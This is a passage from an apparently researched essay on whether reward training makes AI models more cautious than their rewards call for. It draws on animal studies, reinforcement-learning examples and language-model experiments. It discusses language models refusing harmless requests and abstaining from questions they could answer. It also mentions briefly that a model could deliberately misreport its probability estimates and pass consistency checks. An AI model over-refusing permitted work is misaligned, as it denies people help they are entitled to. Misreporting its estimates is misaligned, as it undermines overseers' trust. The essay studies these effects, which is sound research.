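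In a simulation of the arena, the researchers trained a program called TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead. It received +1 for reaching the goal without capture and −1 for being caught. They made the reward and penalty equal in size because a drink of water and a puff of air are both fairly mild for a mouse. Like the mice, the program could locate the predator only when it was in view.

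The mice succeeded in 86% of runs and the program in about 80%, but they moved differently. About 70% of the mice's paths stayed close to the walls, compared with none of the program's. The mice visited 77% of the arena and the program 21%. Mice often paused near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, while the program headed straight for the goal. Mice also avoided the robot after a single puff, whereas the program changed its behaviour only after several.

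Han and colleagues then made two changes to the training. First, they multiplied the penalties by 200 when the program learned from bad experiences. This made its paths more varied and kept it closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. So they added a penalty for situations in which the program predicted much better results from some moves than from others, as it did when the predator was near. The table compares the mice with the program before and after both changes.

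| | Original program | Changed program | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting near the start | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Overlap with places the mice visited | 20.9% | 86.1% | |

The overlap measures only whether the program and the mice went to the same places, not how often or in what order. The changed program still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Its training was unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only with certain settings. Han and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't report how often the changed program reached the goal.

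The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 steer the simulated mouse, using a picture of the arena and a written description of the task. The model went straight in, while describing its plan as "Moving cautiously towards the goal", and dodged the predator once it came into view. They ran only a few trials because of the expense. Nobody had trained the model on this task's reward, so its boldness is weak evidence about what reward training does.

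### Why the mice were more careful

Han and colleagues suggest that the program was reckless because standard reinforcement learning has no notion of mortality, but the rewards could be a simpler explanation. With +1 for success and −1 for capture, a dash to the goal is worthwhile whenever the chance of capture is below 50%. With a penalty of 200 for capture, the chance must be below about 0.5%. A program that learns from its reward should become much more careful after such a change, and this one did. That fits the view that caution depends on how much worse one error is than the other, whether evolution or a designer sets that ratio. But the program also needed the second change before it would wait, so the ratio isn't the whole explanation.

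The mice may have been more cautious than the experiment's reward justified, since the worst outcome was a puff of air. Han and colleagues think the mice kept to the walls because of inborn tendencies, as they continued to do it however well they had mastered the task. The same behaviour might be about right for the dangers their ancestors faced, which included owls and other predators that killed them.

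The success rates suggest the opposite. If every failed run ended in capture, the mice would have averaged 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 per run on the program's own reward, and the program 0.60. But the mice took twice as long. Counting only time in the arena, the program earned about 0.085 per step and the mice about 0.051. The mice would earn more per minute only if at least 7 seconds passed between runs. Whether they were too careful therefore depends partly on whether time counts, and the stated reward included no penalty for time.

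The mice may have succeeded more often because they had better information, rather than a lower threshold. A mouse that waits at the entrance may see where the robot is and choose a better route. Better information can reduce captures without adding needless detours, which a lower threshold cannot do. The gap of six percentage points could also come from differences between a real arena and a simulated one.

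Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the mice know where the robot is at all times, perhaps by having it emit a constant sound. If the mice then stopped waiting, they had probably been waiting for information. If they still waited when the robot was far away, that would suggest they inherited more caution than the danger in the arena justifies.

### An experiment to settle the point

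A direct test would give evolution and reward training the same task, one with a known best policy. The example with the strong and weak cues would work well. Researchers could train one group of small networks on reward and breed another by mutation and selection, with the same penalties for errors in both groups. The table gives the best policy at three ratios between the penalties for the two kinds of error.

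| Miss penalty ÷ false-alarm penalty | Best policy | Cases with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong cue only | 7.8% |
| 19 | Either cue | 36% |
| 200 | Always | 100% |

The reward training would have to use a method that preserves these ratios, which standard GRPO does not. If both groups came close to the best policy at every ratio, the evolutionary argument would apply to reward training, but only as a claim about the penalties the designers had chosen. If the reward-trained networks raised too many alarms at the first two ratios, the training itself would be adding caution, and if they raised too few at the last two, it would be adding boldness.

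The researchers could test whether mortality matters in itself by running two versions of the task. In one, a miss would end the run, and the network would lose all the reward it could still have earned. In the other, a miss would bring a penalty equal to that loss, and the run would continue. A network that maximises average reward should be equally cautious in both. A difference in caution would support Han and colleagues' explanation.

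A choice between types A and B would test whether multiplicative growth leads selection and training on reward to favour different types. When all members of a type share the same luck, selection should favour A and training on average reward should favour B. If each individual had its own luck, selection should also favour B. *Beyond expected value* (2025) proposes a training objective that gives weight λ to long-run growth and 1 − λ to average reward. If the reward is the yearly multiplier and growth is its average logarithm, training with this objective should switch from B to A when λ rises above about 0.25.

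The final step would be to repeat the cue task with a language model. Unlike a small network that starts with random weights, a language model begins reward training with habits picked up from human writing, so it may already be cautious. To find out how much of its caution the reward added, researchers would have to measure its alarms before and after reward training and compare both figures with the best policy.

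## Whether learning by trial and error adds caution that the reward does not call for

In most of the examples so far, a model raised too many alarms because its reward penalised them too lightly. Even with the right penalties, a model could be more cautious than its reward calls for if its way of learning kept it from finding the best policy. The models that stopped answering questions they could solve are one example, and research on how people and organisations learn suggests a more general cause.

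### Mistakes that nobody discovers

A bank finds out about its mistake when it lends to someone who defaults, but not when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. They argue that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will become biased against options that start badly, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. The name refers to a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too, as Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*.

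Alarms can have the same effect. If raising an alarm hides what would have happened without it, a learner discovers its misses but not its false alarms.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses whether to act or hold back. Acting gives a reward of +2 or −1 with equal chance, an average of +0.5, and holding back always gives 0, so the best policy is always to act. This learner acts until the average of its results falls below zero, and then holds back permanently.

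Let q be the probability that it ever gives up. Half the time the first result is −1 and it gives up at once. Otherwise it is 2 points ahead, and its total has to fall by 3 points before it gives up. Since losses come one point at a time, and the chance of ever falling by one point is q, the chance of falling by three is q³. Therefore

q = 1/2 + q³/2

The solution is q ≈ 0.62. The equation also holds for q = 1, but that solution doesn't apply because a learner that gains on average isn't certain to fall behind. So 62% of these learners abandon the better option, most of them after a single try. Over 100 decisions, the whole group averages about 20 points per learner, while a learner that always acted would earn 50.

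The effect disappears if the learner also sees the reward it would have received for acting. Its average reward for acting then keeps changing even when it doesn't act, and it starts acting again when the average recovers. After 20 decisions, only 6% of such learners would have an average below zero, and after 100 decisions about one in 2,000 would.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also weakens the effect, but makes a learner persist longer with options that really are bad. If the learner in the example acted ten times before judging the results, its chance of giving up would fall from 62% to 24%. But if the reward for acting were +1 or −2 instead, the original learner would lose 1.6 points on average before giving up, while the one that waited for ten results would lose at least 5.

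The bias can appear even when a learner only tries an option less often after a bad start, rather than giving it up. Denrell (2024) gives an example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, in which an option's payoff averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two results average −1, they make up two-thirds of the evidence, and the expected final average is −0.67. If they average +1, they make up only a sixth of the evidence, and the expected final average is +0.17. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

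Denrell also shows that the bias fades as the number of tries grows, and that it reverses if people try an option more often after a bad start. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't remove the bias entirely. In his model, learners who do this are right on average, but more than half of them end up rating the option lower than they did at the start.

### Bees that avoid the variable flower

The same bias can appear in learners bred to collect as much reward as possible. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) bred simulated bees for how much nectar they gathered. Each bee made 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers, steered by a small neural network with inherited rules for learning. One colour held more nectar on average, and the colours swapped partway through each bee's life. After 500 generations, five of the ten populations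 had learned to follow the better colour.

The researchers then gave bees from these populations flowers of two colours with the same average amount of nectar. Every flower of one colour held 0.5 microlitres, while half the flowers of the other held 1 microlitre and the rest were empty. The bees clearly preferred the steady colour. They might have inherited this preference, because steady flowers had been the better ones while the bees evolved. To test this, Niv and colleagues bred new populations in fields where both colours were steady and differed only in amount. These bees also avoided the variable flowers, although they had never met any before.

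The bees preferred the steady colour because they learned fast. After each landing, a bee moved its estimate of that colour about 80% of the way towards the latest result, so one empty flower could lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.1. The bee then switched to the steady colour and could not correct the low estimate while it stayed there. Learning this fast was useful because the colours swapped. Niv and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any learning rate above zero produces some preference for the steady flower, and that this preference grows with the rate.

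The bees lost no nectar by being cautious, since both colours held the same amount on average. The same behaviour would have been over-caution if the variable colour had held slightly more on average. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of house sparrows, cites earlier work in which learning rules did lead to a safer but less profitable choice.

Evolution may also offset the bias. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) bred simulated learners that could give different weights to good and bad surprises. In six of the seven stable environments, evolution favoured learning more from good surprises in every run, which would make a learner slower to give up after bad luck. In the richest environment, where the two options gave rewards 45% and 95% of the time, it favoured learning more from bad surprises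 in 64% of runs. The researchers attribute this pattern to a general advantage in learning more from whichever kind of result is rarer. Neither option was safe in these tests, so the results bear on caution only indirectly.

### The path along the cliff

A learner has to try some moves at random to find out what works, and those random moves can make caution temporarily worthwhile. In a standard textbook example, a learner crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each step loses 1 point, and stepping off a cliff loses 100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge, and a tenth of the learner's moves are random.

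Two common learning methods give different results here. Q-learning rates each move as if the learner would choose perfectly from then on, so it comes to prefer the path along the cliff edge, where random moves sometimes take it over. Sarsa rates each move by what the learner actually does next, including its random moves, so it comes to prefer a longer path away from the edge. If a quarter of the random moves beside the cliff lead over it, each step there has a 2.5% chance of a fall, which adds an average loss of 2.5 points to the 1 point lost for the step.

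Sarsa therefore earns more reward during training, and its caution is right by that measure. Once the random moves stop, walking along the edge is safe and the detour loses a few points on every trip. If the random moves instead decrease gradually to zero during training, both methods end up on the shortest path.

*On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online textbook, shows the same dependence in another small world. When 20% of moves are random, Sarsa's learned values for a certain square are 9.3 for going right and 7.9 for going up. When 10% are random, the values are 13.0 and 14.0, so going up becomes the preferred move, as it is with Q-learning.

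Language models also choose their words partly at random during reward training, and GRPO scores the answers they produce. If developers later run a model with less randomness, it might be more cautious than it needs to be, because it learned to allow for slips it no longer makes. This extrapolates from grid worlds, and the effect could be very small.

### A learner with built-in fear

Initial caution can also limit what a learner finds out. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated a learner with two parts. One part used ordinary reinforcement learning and combined rewards and punishments in a single score. The other was a fear system that learned only about punishments and pushed the learner to withdraw from them. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much influence the fear system had.

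The learner had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. It incurred less pain over 1,000 attempts with a fixed weight of 0.5 on fear than with a weight of 0.1, but it needed more steps. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it often failed to find the goal and wandered for a long time. The researchers also tried a flexible weight that rose when results were surprising and fell as they became predictable. The learner with this weight incurred almost as little pain as the one with a weight of 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

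In a second maze, fear made the learner too cautious even when judged by the reward alone. Turning left led to a reward of 0.1, while turning right led to a reward of 1, but only after painful squares that took off at least 0.5. Allowing for the delay, the right side was slightly better, and a learner without fear went to each side about equally often. With a higher fixed weight on fear, the learner visited the right side less often, and its estimates near the turn reflected the large reward less. It took the smaller reward, much as the bees kept to the steady flower. This mistake lost little reward because the right side was only slightly better.

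To test whether people's fear is also flexible, Mahajan and colleagues had 28 volunteers play a virtual reality game with jellyfish. In each of 240 rounds, a volunteer either touched a jellyfish or withdrew from it, and a wrong choice usually brought an electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the game. A model with flexible fear fitted the volunteers' choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear. However, direct measures of their behaviour showed no statistically significant effect, so the evidence for flexible fear comes from comparing how well the models fit. A simpler factor, a general readiness to touch or withdraw, improved the fit for choices the most.

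The journal eLife published the reviewers' comments with the paper. Two of the three reviewers were largely positive, but the third doubted that the simulations showed any advantage for a separate fear system. The researchers hadn't tested whether an ordinary learner with larger punishments would behave the same way. Mahajan and colleagues conceded that it might, and said they don't claim a separate fear system is necessary. The third reviewer also found the game too artificial, since few people would go on touching jellyfish after dozens of stings. Another reviewer pointed out that the simulated learner had to practise its withdrawals beforehand, which would expose a real animal to great danger. The researchers replied that evolution could have taken the place of this practice.

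The designers of these simulations built in the fear, so it did not come from trial and error. But language models may also be cautious before reward training begins, because earlier training may have taught them to refuse.

### When every attempt is a refusal

A reward that penalizes refusals of harmless requests may still fail to correct them, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt gets the same score. The table shows calculated rates, not measured ones, for how often a model would refuse on every attempt if attempts were independent.

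| Share of attempts that are refusals | All 8 attempts refuse | All 64 attempts refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | less than 0.001% |
| 95% | 66% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

At a refusal rate of 95%, about a third of the groups of eight would still contain an answer, so a high refusal rate slows learning without stopping it. In Che and colleagues' formula for models that rarely answer, the average push towards answering is proportional to the chance of answering. A model would therefore need about ten times as much training to stop refusing a prompt it answers once in 1,000 attempts as one it answers once in 100.

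Experiments on maths problems support the first step of this reasoning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers collected 190 problems that a small model solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When they trained on these problems with GRPO, the reward signal vanished and the penalty for straying from the starting model dominated the updates, which keeps a model roughly where it started.

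Too much supervised fine-tuning can put a model in this position. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that, after such overtraining, 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of reward training. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and g is the number of attempts, the share of groups without a signal is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

When a model succeeds in fewer than about 8% of its attempts, more than half of its groups of eight attempts contain no successes. Developers may not be able to detect this from the average reward alone, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training on reward, advises them to record the share of these groups from the first step.

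*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which models tuned to be helpful refuse so rarely that reward training can't teach them when to refuse. Group sampling therefore tends to preserve a model's initial habit, whether that is refusing too much or too little. The paper's remedy is to pair every wrong answer in training with an artificial refusal of the same question, so that the model learns from refusals it would almost never have produced on its own.

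Che and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing that training can add caution, because the models that stopped answering had answered at first. Once the smaller model had stopped, the researchers measured the reward's push towards answering and the pull back towards the starting model, and both were zero. Their theory predicts that a model can eventually start answering again, as the larger one did, but only after a very long time. They also show that the pull wouldn't fade if developers measured the distance from the starting model in the opposite direction. This change would help a model that learned silence during training, but not one that refused from the start.

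These models were abstaining from difficult questions, not refusing harmless requests. Refusals of harmless requests can have a simpler cause. Refusing a plainly harmful prompt is usually the easiest way to earn a high safety score, so training on such prompts alone does nothing to discourage a model from refusing everything. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix harmless prompts into their training to prevent this. If refusals spread without such a mixture, the cause would be a reward that never penalised false alarms.

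Kim and Kumar also think that models explore too little within their reasoning. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four openly available models and found that the models rarely followed a harmful line of thought. A model that stops at the first sign of danger may never reach the harmless reading of an ambiguous request. They therefore reward a model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for giving a safe final answer. They report that this reduces false refusals, which fits their explanation, but the method changes the reward as well as the amount of exploration, so the reduction may not come from exploration alone.

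A language model also doesn't learn each prompt separately. If it always refuses to explain how to kill a stuck computer process but sometimes explains how to kill weeds, rewarding the explanation about weeds may make it more likely to answer the question about the process. The model could then start answering many prompts that the arithmetic suggests it would keep refusing. But caution can also spread from one prompt to others, as it did in Che and colleagues' models.

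Developers have several ways to deal with groups of responses that all score the same, but some would do little to fix stuck refusals. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that discard such groups and draw new ones, and others that predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them. Skipping saves computing time, but it would also pass over harmless prompts that the model always refuses. Drawing new groups could eventually produce an answer, but at a refusal rate of 99.9%, finding one would take about 125 groups of eight on average.

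### Experiments that would settle the point

Researchers could test whether a model keeps refusing harmless prompts because it too rarely tries answering them. They would sort harmless prompts by how often the model refuses them, then train two copies of the model, scoring helpful answers 1 and refusals 0. The first copy would make eight attempts at each prompt. For the second, the researchers would replace one of the eight attempts with a helpful answer written in advance. If only the first copy kept refusing the prompts it had refused most often, a lack of exploration would be the cause. If both copies stopped refusing, the model must have learned enough from other prompts to answer these.

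Another experiment could test whether trial and error adds caution to a model that starts without any. Researchers could start with a model that answers half the time, and give each answer a reward of +2 or −1 at random and each refusal 0, as in the worked example. They would have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division would make a lone +2 and a lone −1 count equally. In a second set of runs, whenever the model refused, the program would also show it the reward an answer would have received. If the model refused more often in the first set than in the second, that would be the hot stove effect in a language model.

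The researchers could then swap the rewards, so that refusing gave +2 or −1 and answering gave 0. The hot stove effect is a bias against whichever option has variable results, so if it were affecting the model, the model would now refuse too rarely.

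## Whether the caution lies in the model's judgement or in its threshold for acting

If reward training makes a model raise too many alarms, the remedy depends on what the training changed. If it lowered the model's threshold for acting, a hospital can correct that afterwards by telling the model which risks to accept or by having a program compare the model's estimates with a new cut-off. But if the model learned to overestimate danger, the error also affects every other use of its estimates, such as deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects.

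If a model always exaggerates the odds of danger by the same known factor, its estimates can be corrected. But if it gives two patients the same 60% risk when their actual risks are 5% and 40%, no correction to that number can show which patient is at higher risk.

### Measuring the estimate and the threshold

To tell a distorted estimate from a low threshold, a tester needs cases whose outcomes are known. She asks the model how likely danger is in each case and compares the answers with what happened. If the estimates are accurate, about 30% of the cases that the model puts at 30% will be dangerous. She then presents the same cases in new conversations and asks only what to do. The estimate at which the model starts raising alarms is its threshold. Measuring the estimates and the threshold before and after reward training would show which of them the training had changed.

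The tester asks for the estimate and the action in separate conversations because one answer can influence the other. A model that has just written "30%" may choose an action to match, and one that has just sent a patient to hospital may give a high estimate to justify it.

This method also assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on four diagnosis tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

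If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's illness, the decision to refer shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients given the same probability. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 10% chance of being ill and refers half of them. If 18% of the referred patients turn out to be ill and only 2% of the others, the decisions used information that the stated 10% left out.

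All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but most by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The reduction was 5 to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and for two of these three models it was not clearly above zero.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations. Six others were consistent with a weaker version of the rule, and Llama-4 Scout broke it on the fever cases. These checks don't require assuming how heavily the model weighs each error, which nobody knows in advance.

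Missing information makes a threshold harder to measure. In the invented example, a tester who trusted the stated 10% would conclude that the model's threshold was about 10%, although it could be anywhere between 2% and 18%. The same difficulty affects the error-cost ratios in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, which relies on the models' stated estimates to work out those ratios from triage decisions.

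Passing both checks wouldn't prove that a model believes what it states. A model that deliberately misreported its estimates or consistently exaggerated every risk might pass. The checks show whether the stated probability could explain the decisions, but a tester still has to compare it with actual outcomes.

### Whether models differ in how boldly they act

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models differ in how they act on the danger they perceive. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, triaged invented patients and invested in a simulated market. In each trial they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive.

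For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve giving the expected decision at every level of perceived danger. The curve's average height measures how boldly the model acts, and its steepness measures how strongly the model responds to increasing danger.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked in the same order of boldness on all three tasks (drone, triage and investing), but their order of steepness changed from task to task. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six models on the drone task and the most cautious on the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone boldness ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with each of the other two rankings, which could easily be due to chance with six models.

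The stable order among five models suggests that each has a general readiness to take risks, separate from how it reads a particular situation. However, the researchers didn't use the true danger to correct the models' ratings, so a model that exaggerates danger could appear bold. If two models triaged every patient identically, but one rated the danger at 30 and the other at 60, the second would look bolder because it seemed to tolerate more danger.

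The rating and the decision also came from the same trial, so they may have influenced each other. The triage task penalised under-triage more heavily than over-triage, so caution there could have been the right response.

The six models covered a much narrower range of boldness than the 100 people did. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback pushes models towards an average attitude to risk. But six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if training had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether the differences between models come from their original training text, their design or reward training.

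### When models know the penalties but don't use them

A model can also raise a false alarm when it has an accurate estimate and information on how bad each error is, if it fails to combine the two. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous conference submission, tested this ability in three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) using difficult science questions with four possible answers. Each prompt stated the points for a right answer and a wrong one, and a refusal always scored 0.

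They also ran a version that required no scientific knowledge. One of four identical boxes contained a prize, and the model could open a box or leave them all closed. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Points if right | Points if wrong | Science questions refused | Boxes left closed | Best policy with the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 6–42% | 93–99% | Never open |
| 1 | −8 | 5–22% | 97–100% | Never open |
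| 4 | −1 | 4–6% | 2–8% | Always open |
| 1 | 0 | 1–2% | 0% | Always open |

When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models should have refused every science question, but they answered most of them. When a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, even a blind guess would have gained 0.25 points on average, but the models still refused a few. They were too bold when the penalty was large relative to the reward and slightly too cautious when it was small. With the boxes, the same models made nearly the best choices throughout.

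The researchers read 100 of the written responses to each version. The models calculated the expected score in 95 of the responses about boxes but in only four of those about science. In one response, a model put its chance of being right at 95% and concluded that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the possible gain of 1. Answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. A model that refuses like this may not have done the calculation, even though its refusal looks as if it comes from a very low threshold.

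The models scored higher when the researchers split the task into solving the problem, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. These models often didn't act on penalties stated in the prompt, which complicates Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the required confidence in each question. Newer models may act on stated penalties more reliably.

### Putting the costs of errors into training

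The clearest evidence of how penalising misses more heavily affects a model's judgement comes from supervised learning on images, not from reward training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to assign a probability to each possible label for an image. The ordinary training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. Developers can make misses of one label count more by multiplying the loss on images with that label by a weight, which was 99 in this study.

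This weighting changes what the network should report. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, the weighted loss is lowest when the network reports

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The model should report a 50% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 1%, and 92% when the true chance is 10%. The formula multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99, much as the animal that exaggerated danger multiplied the odds of a predator by 19. Simply choosing the label with the highest reported probability then gives a cautious diagnosis.

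The alternative is to train a network with an unweighted loss and apply the formula to its estimates afterwards. If both networks learned equally well, the two methods would give the same inflated predictions. Autor and colleagues compared them on chest X-rays and on photographs of everyday objects.

For the X-rays, they used 91,324 images, each labelled with a single disease or as showing none. In separate experiments, they gave the extra weight to pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, and infiltration (a shadow on the lung). For the photographs, they used a larger type of network and gave the extra weight to the label hardest to recognise. This was cats in the set with 10 labels and maple trees in the set with 100. They trained five networks for each method and label.

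The table gives the average of each network's best result on images it hadn't trained on. The loss counts the chosen label 99 times as heavily as any other, as it did when the weighted networks were trained. The diagnosis score gives credit for correct final labels, using the same weights.

| Label with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Diagnosis score, weighted training | Diagnosis score, adjusted afterwards |
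|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting the estimates afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every case. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower, and adjustment was ahead throughout training in all five runs. For every label except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best weighted run. The final diagnoses improved less, because a better probability often leads to the same diagnosis.

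Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of the loss. The loss affects how the network chooses a prediction from the information it extracts from an image, and how much the network gains by learning to extract more. The loss's weights make the choice suitably cautious, but they can also reduce the gain from learning.

Suppose a network can only predict a 50% chance of pneumonia for each patient in a group, but could learn to split the group into equal halves with chances of 20% and 80%. With equal weights, learning this would reduce its loss by 28%. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia, its prediction would change from 99% for everyone to 96% for one half and 99.7% for the other. Because the predictions change so little, the loss would fall by only 15%. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the network could predict pneumonia every time, and using the X-ray would not reduce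 its loss at all.

This explanation works less well for rare diseases. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and the researchers note that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. If a network learned to split patients with a 0.3% chance of pneumonia into equal groups at 0.1% and 0.5%, its loss would fall by about 8% with the weights and 4% without them. Three of the researchers had earlier trained networks only to detect pneumonia, and found a much smaller effect. When a network has to tell many diseases apart, the weights also make mistakes about all the other diseases relatively unimportant, so it may learn less about X-rays in general.

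Random noise could also have contributed. Roughly 200 training images of pneumonia carried nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the network could have learned accidental features of those few images. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because it predicts that unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment, and it didn't. But unadjusted estimates do badly on the weighted loss because they haven't been inflated, so that comparison doesn't rule out noise.

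Whatever the cause, the weighted networks worked from less accurate information. A hospital could reverse the adjustment formula to turn their inflated predictions back into ordinary probabilities, but this wouldn't supply distinctions the networks had failed to learn.

Reward training might have a similar effect. In the earlier example with strong and weak cues, always raising the alarm is the best policy once a miss is more than 63 times as bad as a false alarm. Beyond that point, a reward that scored only alarms would not teach the model what the cues mean. If developers later decided that misses were only 19 times as bad, the model might not have learned what it needed to raise fewer alarms.

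### Fine-tuning on self-doubt

Supervised fine-tuning on text with no penalties attached can also make language models more hesitant. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote the reactions as someone with a particular belief about herself would. Three of the beliefs were negative (worthless, unlovable and incapable), and three were their opposites. The fine-tuned models' replies expressed self-doubt more than fear of danger.

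Each version of a model trained on about 343 reactions that expressed one belief. Each version then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The questions covered topics that the training hadn't covered, such as how a person explains an event or what she does next. The trained belief's share of the chosen replies rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 17%. Fine-tuning on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't produce this change.

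Wu and colleagues also tested five sets of trained models on 817 factual questions with "I don't know" added as an option. They compared the probability of that option in models trained on "incapable" and "capable" reactions, using only the questions that both versions answered correctly when the option was absent. The probability was 10 to 20% in the "incapable" versions and 3 to 4% in the "capable" versions, making it 2.7 to 5.6 times as high in the "incapable" version, depending on the set. The two versions could answer about the same number of questions correctly, so the extra abstention was not due to a lack of knowledge.

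Part of the difference may come from the "capable" versions becoming bolder. Comparing versions with opposite beliefs doesn't show how far either moved from the original model.

The training also changed the models' predictions. In questions about social situations, models trained on "unlovable" reactions gave hostile or otherwise negative treatment a probability 12 to 15 points higher than models trained on "lovable" ones. For "incapable" and "capable", the difference was 8 to 9 points. Models trained on negative beliefs were also 4 to 18 points less accurate on social questions.

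The models' confidence fell too, but this can't be the whole reason they abstained more. The next table compares the effects of two negative beliefs in one trained set from each model family. Each figure is the difference from the result under the opposite belief.

| Model | Belief in training | Fall in stated confidence (scale of 1 to 9) | Rise in "I don't know" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worthless | 2.4 | 2.7 |
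| Llama-3.1-8B | Incapable | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Worthless | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Incapable | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Worthless | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Incapable | 0.7 | 11.9 |

In Llama and Qwen, both beliefs lowered confidence by about the same amount, but the "incapable" belief increased abstention far more. In Gemma, the "incapable" belief lowered confidence less than the other belief but still increased abstention more. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed both how likely the models thought they were to be right and how readily they answered at a given level of confidence. The researchers did not measure the two on the same questions in a way that would fully separate them.

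Another result suggests that the models learned a general way of talking more than a new way of judging situations. The researchers measured how likely a Llama model was to give each reply after the bare instruction "Say something", and subtracted this from its preference for the reply in the questionnaire. After this subtraction, the shift towards the trained belief fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer distinguished that belief from the others. A one-sentence prompt or a description of a character could reproduce most of the changes in behaviour without any training. The models may partly have been playing an anxious character, and a developer might reverse some of that with instructions. However, the effects weakened but persisted when the researchers removed the training prompt or told the model that it was a helpful assistant.

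### What would show how reward training changes judgement

Stich's critics recommend combining accurate estimates with a cautious rule for acting, and Autor and colleagues' results support this as a way to build a classifier. But the critics claim that success tends to produce that combination, and a training method can fail to produce it even when it would work better. Wu and colleagues' models made gloomier and less accurate judgements about social situations because they had imitated gloomy reactions. That is closer to the possibility Stich described, although nothing in their training rewarded false alarms for preventing misses.

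None of these five studies trains some models on reward and others by supervised fine-tuning, then measures the estimates and decisions of both groups. Researchers could do this with invented patients whose chance of an emergency is known, starting with copies of one model and treating a miss as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. One copy would learn from examples of the best decisions at this ratio, and another from rewards for its own decisions, using a training method that preserves the ratio. Both would train on the same patients until they raised about the same number of alarms. Otherwise, any difference in their estimates might only reflect how much practice each had at raising alarms.

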